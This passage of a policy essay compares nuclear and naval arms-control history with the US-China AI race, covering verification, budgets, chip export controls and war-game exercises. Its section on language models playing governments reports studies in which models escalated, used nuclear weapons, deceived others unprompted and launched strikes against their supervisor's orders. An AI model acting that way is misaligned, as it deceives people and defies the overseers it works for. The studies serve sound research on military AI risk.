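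States could tolerate inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because civilian reactors contain few military secrets, but the focus on civilian sites let members hide weapons work elsewhere. Iraq was a member and hid much of its nuclear programme before the Gulf War. Coe and Vaynman see the same pattern in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which required close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of military bases. They defend the compromise, arguing that Iran might have found a stricter deal too dangerous to accept.

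Most of the states that received civilian technology were not competing for first place. Boudreaux and colleagues, as cited in Hatz's review, argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in keeping other states from getting nuclear weapons. The treaty did not stop the superpowers from building more of their own. The world had fewer than 40,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty opened for signature and about 70,000 in 1986. This bargain is therefore a better precedent for AI proposals to restrain third countries than for proposals to restrain the United States and China.

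### Did better inspections make the difference?

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is Coe and Vaynman's best evidence that inspection itself can decide the outcome of arms control. The treaty eliminated a class of land-based missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could not track reliably. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realized that the Soviets would have the same right in America. Officials called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have opened even a Kellogg's cereal plant to Soviet inspectors.

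A technical solution helped with inspections. The Soviet Union made the banned SS-20 missile in the same factory as the permitted SS-25, and the two had identical first stages. American engineers designed a sensor for the factory gate that measured the second stage through the closed canister, so inspectors could identify a banned missile without learning how the permitted one worked. The Soviet leadership also changed its mind about inspections, concluding that the generals opposed them largely to hide disorder in their own forces, which would be embarrassing to reveal but not dangerous.

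Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West regardless of how risky inspections seemed. A government that wants an agreement has reason to decide that inspections are harmless, so Soviet leaders may have seen less risk in them partly because they wanted a deal. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) asks why adversaries negotiate at all before considering how they could verify an agreement.

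The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank, doubts that hostile states will ever limit the weapons they need most, and argues that Washington tends to overlook violations to keep the arms control process going. The biological weapons case supports this view, but the elimination of the INF missiles counts against it. In *Why Arms Control?*, Wolfsthal (2020) says, by contrast, that verified agreements arguably kept the nuclear competition from getting worse. Both claims are hard to test because nobody can observe how the Cold War would have gone without the treaties.

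### After New START

Most of the arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow have ended. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). The pandemic halted inspections in 2020 and the invasion of Ukraine kept them from resuming, so each side had to rely largely on its own intelligence.

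New START expired in February 2026. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, and saw little agreement about what might follow. Moscow says it offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if Washington did the same, but got no answer, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, which relays the Russian broadcaster RT. On 20 October the Kremlin's spokesman called the lack of any treaty framework extremely dangerous.

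The number of parties is now an obstacle. President Trump wants China in any new agreement, but Beijing objects that its arsenal is much smaller, while Moscow wants British and French weapons taken into account. In November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but such a statement does not limit any country's warheads. Blinova (2026) reported the agreement in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, for the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

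### Where the comparison with AI holds and fails

An AI data centre, like a battleship, is large and takes time to build, and it needs power lines and cooling that a satellite can see. States could probably count the biggest ones without inspectors, as they counted ships in 1922. But the programs running inside are as hard to see as the warheads on a missile. A limit on data centres would push competition towards better algorithms and chips, and inspectors who looked at the programs might learn how to copy or sabotage them. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar importance.

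They also mention an option that interwar governments did not take, which was to ban all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Nobody would then have had to tell a tractor factory from a tank factory, but states would have lost motor transport. Similarly, a limit on all large AI systems would be easier to check than a limit on military ones, but it would sacrifice medical and commercial uses too. How much governments would give up for easier verification depends on how dangerous they think the technology is.

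Hatz finds the comparison between advanced chips and uranium useful up to a point. Chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain, which gives governments something to control. But they are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect, and a trained model can spread by copying, which has no nuclear parallel. Governments also lack a shared view of the danger from AI. By contrast, the destruction of Hiroshima showed everyone what an atomic bomb could do, and for a few years serious people discussed handing nuclear technology to an international body.

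The difficulty of keeping secrets may be one of the closer parallels between nuclear weapons and AI. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its security, and Ord, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, infers that rivals would also be close behind an AI leader. Hatz concludes that the analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it shows which policies are unlikely to transfer. The Baruch Plan, for example, is a warning to any leader that asks its rival to stop first and promises to share later.

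In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover Institution paper, Ferguson (2026) uses nuclear history to argue for détente between the United States and China. He writes that the Soviets put off arms limitation until they had caught up, but that China should negotiate now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable to an American attack. He also wants Washington to show restraint, since he thinks Beijing has good reason to be afraid.

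The Soviet Union, however, was behind and vulnerable in 1946 and chose to build a bomb, while Japan was behind in 1921 and agreed to naval limits. One likely difference is that Stalin could expect to catch up within a few years, whereas Japan's leaders expected an open race to leave them further back and got a promise about Pacific bases in exchange for signing. Whether Ferguson is right may therefore depend on what Beijing expects. Chinese leaders have reason to negotiate early if they think export controls on chips will keep them behind, but reason to wait if they think they can make their own chips in five years.

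### What replaced military spending after the Cold War

None of these cases shows what states do with the money they save. The end of the Cold War is a better test, because the main rivalry eased and military budgets fell sharply. These are approximate figures for the US federal government as percentages of gross domestic product (GDP):

| | 1989 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Health, pensions, education and other social programmes | 10.2 | 11.0 |
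| Interest on debt | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Everything else | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Total spending | 20.6 | 17.6 |
| Budget balance | −2.7 | +2.3 |

Defence fell from 26.5 to 16.5 per cent of the federal budget. Social programmes rose from half of the budget to more than 60 per cent, mostly because the total shrank rather than because defence savings went to them. As a share of GDP they grew by 0.8 points while defence lost 2.6, and an ageing population and rising medical costs would have pushed them up anyway. The larger change was in borrowing, as a deficit became a surplus. Lower defence spending accounted for about half of the improvement and higher tax revenue for most of the rest. Less government borrowing leaves more savings for private investment, and in the late 1990s much of that investment went into computers and telecommunications.

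The Russian case is of little use as evidence. Soviet military spending in the late 1980s was an estimated 15 to 17 per cent of national product, according to Coe and Vaynman's appendix, and Russia's share fell below 5 per cent in the 1990s. But the economy shrank by about two-fifths, so the government had few gains to distribute.

The Cold War ended because one side collapsed, not because two strong states agreed to hold back. The détente of the 1970s is closer to what diplomats hope for with AI, but it did much less to reduce military spending than the end of the Cold War did. American defence spending fell as a share of GDP, largely because the Vietnam War ended, while Soviet spending stayed level or kept rising despite SALT I.

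Between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s, the Pentagon's budget for buying weapons fell by more than half in cash terms, but its budget for research and development hardly changed, even after the Soviet Union collapsed. Research is the part of a military budget that most resembles reinvestment in AI.

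## What governments and companies do with the gains

Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle generated $542.9 billion in cash from operations in the first nine months of 2026 and spent more than that, $556.9 billion, on capital expenditure (buildings and equipment). A year earlier, capital expenditure had taken about two-thirds of their cash. A state that behaved this way would fit the claim about reinvestment very well, but companies have owners who want a profit, so their spending is only indirect evidence of what governments fear.

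### Company money and state money

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that at the end of October, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest $720–740 billion in 2026, up from at least $640 billion in January. This is more than 2 per cent of American GDP, though some of it has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company invested in the third quarter.

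The research firm Rhodium Group estimates that China's AI build-out is 15 to 20 per cent the size of the American one. It expects 13 listed Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025, according to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026).

The US government spends very little by comparison. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts federal non-defence AI research and development at $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, less than half of 1 per cent of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026. The Chinese state contributes a larger share, but estimates of its size are rough. It set up a 60 billion yuan national AI fund in 2025, and Bank of America estimated that government would supply about 400 billion of the 600–700 billion yuan invested in Chinese AI that year. That is hard to reconcile with Rhodium's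 figures, which imply that 13 companies alone invested about 460 billion yuan. Part of the difficulty is that a data centre built by a state-owned company can count as either public or private investment.

Military budgets are even harder to compare. The Pentagon's request for 2026 was the first to list autonomous systems separately, at $13.4 billion, most of it for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. China publishes a total for defence but no figure for AI. Researchers at Georgetown University estimated in 2021, from procurement records, that China's armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That estimate is old, and neither country publishes details of its classified programmes, so nobody can tell from open sources which military spends more on AI.

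A government that spends little may still have a strategic motive, because it can also help its companies with contracts, permits and trade rules. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a study for the British policy institute Chatham House, describes the growing ties between AI companies and armed forces as "patriotic tech". Private investment in defence companies exceeded $48 billion in 2025. But companies and governments can have different interests. Segal recounts how the Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, while the US military was using the company's model in operations in Iran. Segal sees little doubt that in China the Communist Party is in command.

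### How much of the money comes from AI

Little of the current spending on AI is reinvested AI revenue. Rhodium estimates that revenue from the Chinese companies' AI labs covers less than 8 per cent of what the companies will invest this year. Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud company, earned 17.9 billion yuan from AI products in the third quarter and invested 50.5 billion (饶 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars* reports that Tencent, better known for games and messaging, invested 81.4 billion yuan in the same quarter, more than in the whole of 2025.

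American companies are earning more from AI, but not enough to pay for the expansion. Google's cloud revenue, which includes ordinary storage and computing, doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), but its capital expenditure was $51.4 billion. Advertising covers much of the difference, and companies are borrowing more. Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the same quarter. JPMorgan expects the world's big AI companies to borrow $450 billion on bond markets in 2027, up from $368 billion this year.

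Governments and companies have therefore barely begun to do what the claim describes. Companies are spending gains they expect to make, and governments do not yet have much AI income to distribute. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, argues that investment has to come before growth and that computing capacity should pay for itself within three years. He expects his company's spending to peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and its cash flow to turn positive later in 2028. If AI becomes profitable, how governments use the tax revenue will be better evidence of their priorities than anything they have done so far.

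### Profit, growth or fear

Companies may be investing because they expect a commercial return. Governments may be supporting them to promote economic growth, as they do with railways or universities, or because they fear a rival. All three motives would lead to high investment, but they differ in other ways.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial return | Companies build where they expect customers, and cut back when expected profits fall | Investment that continues after its backers stop expecting a profit |
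| Ordinary growth policy | Governments fund skills, infrastructure and adoption, and would do so without a rival | Rules that give up income at home to slow another country |
| Strategic fear | Governments accept losses to hold a rival back, and replace private money if it runs out | Sales of advanced technology to the rival, or a shortage of funds that the state does nothing about |

Executives' statements to investors strongly support the commercial explanation. Amazon said in October that its cloud business could grow by more than 40 per cent a year in 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald, who tracks how often the companies mention superintelligence, counted no mentions by Amazon or Google for the third quarter.

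However, executives give different reasons to different audiences. In a 2025 submission to the US government, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". A company has reason to talk about profit to shareholders and about China to officials who can relax its regulation, so neither statement is good evidence of its motive.

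Investors have recently become less patient. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft lost $900 billion in market value in a single day after reporting their third-quarter results, yet they still expect to invest more in 2027. The simplest explanation is that each company fears losing customers to the others, though they could also have a motive other than profit. That fear can produce a race even without government involvement.

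China's shortage of AI funding is a useful test of how much Beijing fears its rivals. Logan Wright of Rhodium thinks financing will probably limit Chinese AI more than the lack of advanced chips in the long run. A government that considered AI a matter of national survival could tell state banks to lend companies whatever they needed. If Wright is right, Beijing has not done this on the necessary scale, though it still may. Bego expects governments could come under pressure to support AI companies if investors pull out. A rescue justified by rivalry would be much better evidence of fear than private investment during a boom.

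### What export controls reveal

Export controls are the best evidence that the US government is acting out of strategic fear, because they cost American companies sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) traces the current system to a rule of 7 October 2022, which restricted sales of advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment, mainly to Chinese companies.

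Washington has since loosened some controls and tightened others. In November 2025, during a trade truce with China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for one year a rule that extended restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. Two months later, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell China the Nvidia H200, a powerful AI chip but not the company's best. The bureau now reviews license applications for these sales case by case, where it previously presumed it would refuse them.

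The January rule limits sales of each product to China and Macau to half the quantity sold to customers in the United States. If Americans buy a million H200s, Chinese companies can buy up to 500,000. The cap reflects a concern with relative gains, because it allows total sales to grow as long as the United States gets at least twice as many chips. President Trump showed a similar concern. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that he suggested selling China Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. The US government also wants income from the trade, and in January it imposed a 25 per cent tariff on chips of this kind that pass through the United States on their way to China.

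Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting them from data centres in other countries. On 19 November 2026 a stricter rule came into force. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give companies based in China, or in about 20 other restricted countries, computing power above a set threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless they are for American companies.

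The stated aim is to prevent foreign actors from using American computing power to "threaten U.S. national security and foreign policy interests" (quoted in Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The bureau will consider applications case by case, and the rule exempts commercial software that recommends products and videos (Legal 500, *'AI Diffusion' 2.0*, 2026). Still, a government interested only in growth would have little reason to stop a Chinese company from renting American chips in Malaysia.

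These changes of direction partly reflect a dispute inside the US administration. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the November rule, although a bureau of the Commerce Department issued it. Shortly before its release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the department was too slow to restrict chip exports. The models described earlier treat the United States as a single player, but its chip policy depends on which officials prevail and how close the next summit is.

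The controls have affected Chinese investment in two ways. Wu said that Alibaba might reduce its long-term plans for computing capacity because of changing policies in several regions. Wu also forecast that its cloud revenue would grow by 30 to 45 per cent next year, compared with 53 per cent in the latest quarter. But the company is also training its next generation of models on its own chips, according to *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips*, a report in the Chinese state outlet Global Times. If Chinese companies learn to make competitive chips, the controls will have slowed them for a time but also given them a reason to build an industry that Washington cannot restrict, which would be an example of the security dilemma.

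### The dispute over China's aims

The US government writes openly about winning in its AI policy documents. A January 2025 executive order commits the country to "global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The government titled its July 2025 strategy *Winning the Race*.

Chinese documents put more weight on using AI. Although the State Council's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mainly about adoption. The policy covers factories, consumer goods, schools, health care and public administration. It aims for intelligent devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, but sets no target for superintelligence. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 plan also call for AI throughout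 the economy, along with "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies.

This looks like a growth policy combined with a fear of dependence on foreign suppliers. In 2025, for example, Chinese regulators told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. That makes sense if the government wanted its own chip industry, but if it were in a hurry to reach superintelligence, it would probably have let them buy the chip.

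There is also evidence that some people in China want to reach the frontier. In 2023 the Politburo, the party's leading body, called for attention to the development of artificial general intelligence. In September 2025 Wu named superintelligence as Alibaba's ultimate goal. Segal adds that Beijing has a comprehensive plan to move civilian technology to the armed forces faster, and that the party steers private companies towards its goals. These facts show that China could use its companies' work for military purposes, but they do not show that its leaders have decided to race for superintelligence.

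Western analysts disagree partly because they mean different things by a race. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, an analysis produced with the Austrian defence ministry, argues that AI is a first-past-the-post contest for the United States and China. This is a judgement about the stakes, and it could be right even if Beijing disagreed. Bego distinguishes races to develop the most advanced models, to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it, and thinks China is better placed in the last two. Rendall and colleagues were judging intentions, and found no public sign that China was trying to reach superintelligence first.

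China's lower spending could mean either that its leaders care mainly about adoption or that they want to race but lack the chips and money. If those limits disappeared, a government that cared mainly about adoption would use cheaper computing power to serve more users, while one that wanted superintelligence would put much more of it into training larger models.

### How far ahead is the United States?

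China appears to trail the United States by much less in model performance than in computing power and revenue. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Späth reports that open-source models consistently catch up with the frontier within months. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites an older comparison, in which the gap in test performance fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. According to Segal, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's computing capacity in large clusters of AI chips in May 2025, while China had 15 per cent. China's AI models earn roughly a tenth of the combined revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic report.

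A country with fewer chips may be able to train a good model but not run it for as many people or soldiers, and a test of the model will not show this. Tests can also understate the gap between two models, because models that answer nearly every question correctly will get similar scores even if one is far better at harder work. Tests usually cover only models that outsiders can use, so they omit those that a company keeps for itself or supplies to an intelligence agency.

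A short lag also doesn't prove that the follower could lead. Späth expects the future gap to depend on a contest between companies that protect their best models and others that try to reproduce them more cheaply. If Chinese developers are catching up partly by copying, the lag measures how quickly they can copy. They would stay a few months behind however fast the leader moved, and if the leader stopped, they might slow down too.

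The value of a seven-month lead depends on how fast AI improves and how soon armed forces can use it, the same factors at issue in the dispute over decisive advantage.

### Rivalry and regulation

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state laws regulating AI, but the ban did not become law. Its supporters had warned that without it the US would lose to China.

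According to the article, such a policy would make the country safer only if three things were true: a lead gained by moving faster would last, regulation would slow developers significantly, and the security gained from the lead would outweigh the harm from weaker safeguards. The first is doubtful if rivals catch up within months. Against the second, the article argues that clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty, and compares AI with cars, where environmental standards helped create companies such as Tesla and BYD. The comparison is only partly convincing, because emissions rules favoured a kind of car that some companies wanted to sell anyway, while a safety test that delays a model by three months costs its developer three months of sales.

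It is harder to establish that rivalry caused the weak regulation. The United States regulated software lightly long before it worried about Chinese AI, and it still has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Companies that dislike regulation for commercial reasons can cite China as a reason to oppose it, as the article acknowledges in saying that the belief persists because it serves powerful interests. China is in the same competition, yet it requires security assessments for many public AI services and requires labels on AI-generated content. Its rules are aimed more at political control than at preventing catastrophic accidents, but they show that a state can feel threatened by a rival and still regulate.

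### Demand from other countries

Many governments outside the two leading powers are investing in AI to avoid depending on those powers. Bego describes growing demand for "sovereign AI", which a country controls itself, and sees expanding markets for military and dual-use systems in the European Union, Britain, Israel, South Korea and Ukraine. Such governments mostly fear that a foreign supplier will cut them off, so their spending is not an arms race in the sense used here. The November rule gives them more reason to worry, since a data centre in Malaysia can now lose access to American chips because of who its customers are.

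Späth considers full independence unrealistic for almost every state, because a few companies or countries control essential parts of the supply chain. He argues that most governments should choose their dependencies carefully instead of trying to build frontier models. If they follow this advice, they will buy more from the United States or China, and competition for those sales will become another part of the rivalry.

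Smaller wars also create demand for military AI. Späth reports that more than 200 Ukrainian companies help make AI-powered drones, and that an American targeting system helped planners select over 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. In an earlier test, a team of about 20 people using the system matched the speed of a 2,000-person operation in the 2003 Iraq war. Such results will probably persuade defence ministries more than benchmark scores will.

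Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that such conflicts are likely to speed up military AI competition among the great powers by demonstrating and spreading new capabilities. They note that 2024 had 61 conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge. Kempkey and colleagues are confident about the direction of the effect but not its size, and think the danger of great-power war depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence.

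This is better evidence for an arms race in drones and targeting than for one in frontier AI. Drone guidance software needs far less computing power than frontier AI, whose data centres account for most of the current investment, so a government could apply all the lessons from Ukraine without spending anything on superintelligence.

### Who else gets a share

The five American companies paid out 9.3 per cent of their operating cash to shareholders in dividends and buybacks in the first nine months of 2026, down from 27.4 per cent a year earlier. Buybacks fell by 83 per cent to $13.6 billion, while dividends rose slightly to $37 billion. Shareholders have given up income now in the hope of larger profits later, so the change fits the commercial explanation and does not require strategic fear as a motive.

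The US government is also waiting for much of its share. A 2025 tax law lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment at once instead of over several years. A company that buys a billion dollars' worth of chips can subtract the whole amount from its taxable profit that year, so heavy investment in AI reduces the revenue available for public services. The government should recover most of the lost tax later, when the company has no deductions left for those chips, but only if the investment is profitable.

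China's AI Plus policy includes promoting AI in teaching, medical care and care for the elderly. If this gives people better services, it shares the gains from AI with the public. It also gives Chinese companies customers and experience, so the same spending can raise living standards and strengthen the industry.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are probably the largest gift to other countries so far. Späth considers them the main reason that less powerful states still have access to advanced AI. Global Times reports that models from the Chinese company Zhipu accounted for more than 60 per cent of open-weight model use in data from the American firm Databricks. Giving models away also helps Chinese companies compete, because it attracts developers and puts pressure on American rivals' prices. China's chip shortage also matters less when users run the models on their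 own hardware.

Exports and aid can serve the same purpose. A July 2025 executive order promotes foreign sales of complete packages of American AI technology, partly to reduce other countries' dependence on technology from US adversaries. China has offered developing countries training and help with AI since 2024. Segal warns that the US government could slow the adoption of American AI abroad if it politicizes its relationship with American companies.

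Rivalry may therefore increase what poorer countries receive, even as it reduces what the two powers spend at home. During the Cold War, both superpowers used aid to win allies. In the decade after it ended, aid from rich countries fell by about a third as a share of their income.

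## What simulations, exercises and surveys show

Budgets show what a government did, but not what it would have done if its rival had behaved differently. In an exercise or a survey, researchers can change the rival's behaviour and see whether participants choose differently, though no real country is at risk.

### People in the role of governments

In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about an AI race, players act as the US and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. They decide what to research, which policies to adopt and whether to cooperate. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) presents an earlier version, which its designers had by then run 30 times. The designers hoped to explore possible futures and to educate people who worked, or wanted to work, on AI policy.

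Facilitators who oversaw 43 games of Intelligence Rising over four years found that races made the game world unstable, and that good endings almost always required cooperation between players with strong reasons to compete. Players often reached international agreements but then had trouble making them robust, as we would expect from the commitment problem.

The facilitators' experience is not a reliable guide to how often players raced or cooperated. Facilitators also help decide what happens after each move, so their views can affect the result. If they believe that racing leads to disaster, games in which players race will probably end in disaster.

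In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants typically spend two hours advising an American president during a crisis. Rich Girven, one of the organisers, reports 52 sessions on nine scenarios in about a year, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. The sessions total more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to an average of about 13 people per session. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations in all.

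The Two Moonshots scenario, which RAND ran six times, bears most directly on racing. Participants first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has already reached AGI and asks the government for support.

Participants often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation to speed up American companies. They also discussed giving them access to sensitive or even classified data. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to accelerate American work or counter China's, while those who worried more about safety would consider giving up some of the American advantage to reach an entente with China. Participants who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even though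 it would bypass normal government procedures.

The participants had all heard the same briefing, so their advice depended on their beliefs about AI as well as on China's behaviour. The proportion on each side is weak evidence of how a real cabinet would divide, since RAND invited a mixture of officials and outsiders.

Nobody in Two Moonshots plays China. The briefing states as fact that Beijing has decided to race, which Rendall and colleagues doubt. The exercise therefore can't show whether China would accept an entente, or what Americans would advise if intelligence reported that China was slowing down. The sum in the briefing is less than a third of what four American companies planned to invest in 2026. It was presumably alarming because of the stated goal and the government behind it.

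Other exercises concern dangers other than a rival's progress. RAND has four times run a scenario in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. In another RAND exercise, held over ten sessions, 119 officials, analysts and experts responded to the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as cabinet members. These exercises show that governments are willing to rehearse for AI accidents and misuse, but they do not test what officials would give up to stay ahead of another country.

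### Language models in the role of governments

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can play a head of government hundreds of times at little cost. The best-known early experiment appears in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). Eight fictional nations, all run by the same model, interacted for 14 turns. Each turn, a nation could message the others and take up to three of 27 actions, which ranged from trade agreements and disarmament to nuclear strikes. Some games began after an invasion or a cyberattack, and others began with no conflict.

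All five models tended to build up their armed forces, although they could have disarmed. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons, and some justified their actions by the need to deter others or strike first. Rivera and colleagues warn that the prompts probably affected these results. Their descriptions of the nations sometimes put them in conflict, with some wanting to change the world order and others to preserve it. The models are also old and include GPT-4 and Claude 2. One was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

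Newer models have produced similar results in some games. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Xu and colleagues tested 12 models in 2025 and found that they took catastrophic actions and deceived others without being told to. Models with better reasoning were no safer, and some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models lead rival nuclear powers through 21 crises. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against itself. In every turn both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one, to represent an accident, and the other side could not tell the difference. These are the results, leaving out the games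 against themselves in the last two columns:

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a deadline, and its opponents took advantage of this. In every game with a known deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons. This fits the theory of repeated games, since nobody can retaliate after the last round. However, the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

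No model made a concession, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions. The mildest action any model chose was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices. When one side used nuclear weapons or threatened to, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

The rules of Payne's games explain part of this. Every crisis ended with one side winning, either outright or by being ahead at the end, so two restrained players could not both succeed, as they can in an arms control negotiation. The games also began in a crisis, so they do not show whether newer models would build up their forces in peacetime, as the models in the 2024 experiment did.

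Some scenarios cast one state as a rising power and the other as a declining one. In all of these games, models reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted. This is weaker evidence than it looks that fear for the balance drives aggression, because the scenarios had suggested this reasoning to the models. One model justified its attack by citing the scenario's statement that the opportunity might not come again.

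Payne also concludes that rivals who find each other credible may escalate faster. Payne bases this on Claude's game against itself, which reached nuclear use by turn 4 and ended by turn 7. But mutual credibility was just as high when GPT-5.2 played itself, and that game lasted 40 turns. With only one such game per model, the difference may come from the models' different tendencies to escalate.

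Models behave differently in other set-ups. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), they faced three geopolitical scenarios and could negotiate, match their rival or escalate. They escalated once in more than 700 decisions. They generally negotiated when the outcomes were worded as gains and matched their rival when the outcomes were worded as losses. Arms races proceed through this kind of matching, so the result is some evidence that fear of loss can start one even among players who avoid extreme risks.

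Results also depend on the model. Payne describes an earlier tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with nearly 32,000 decisions, in which OpenAI's models kept cooperating even with hostile opponents, while Google's Gemini exploited players who cooperated. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) cites a test of seven models on 400 scenarios, in which a small Llama model escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models were most aggressive when they played the role of the United States.

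The 2024 result has therefore held up in war games, where conflict is part of the set-up, but not whenever a model represents a state. There is also reason to doubt that governments would behave like the models. According to Payne, a 2024 comparison found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

Payne finds support in the games for several classic theories of conflict, including Jervis's work on how leaders misread each other. But the models' training data almost certainly included these theories, or a great deal of writing based on them. A model that reasons like a strategist may be repeating what strategists wrote, so its behaviour is not independent evidence for their theories. The simulations are more useful as a warning to any government that plans to take advice from such a model.

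### What the public and experts say

In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) surveyed 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts. To recruit the experts, the researchers emailed 8,000 people who had published at one of the three leading machine learning conferences in the previous three years, offering $50 for ten minutes of their time. Only 1.5 per cent took part, and they may have been unusually interested in the risks.

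Asked "In your opinion, who should manage risks from advanced AI?", more than half of voters and more than half of experts chose a single answer that covered international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations. About 26 per cent of voters and 15 per cent of experts chose technology companies. This is good evidence that people do not want to leave the matter to companies or to single governments. It is weaker evidence of support for a treaty with China, because the answer that included treaties also included non-governmental organisations such as charities.

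The other question was "In your opinion, what should we do about risks from advanced AI?" Respondents could choose to pause progress, slow it down, maintain it or accelerate it. Voters were more likely than experts to want a pause or a slowdown, and they thought AI risks were more likely and more harmful than experts did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues could not tell whether voters were too alarmed or experts too complacent, and noted that experts have some incentive to play down risks they may be causing.

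Later polls also found support for restraint. Roussel and colleagues report that 64 per cent of Americans think superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The figure comes from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and employs two of the paper's co-authors. However, Roussel and colleagues say a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports it. In 2023, about 60 per cent supported the institute's call for a six-month pause, and 43 per cent in a YouGov poll were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction.

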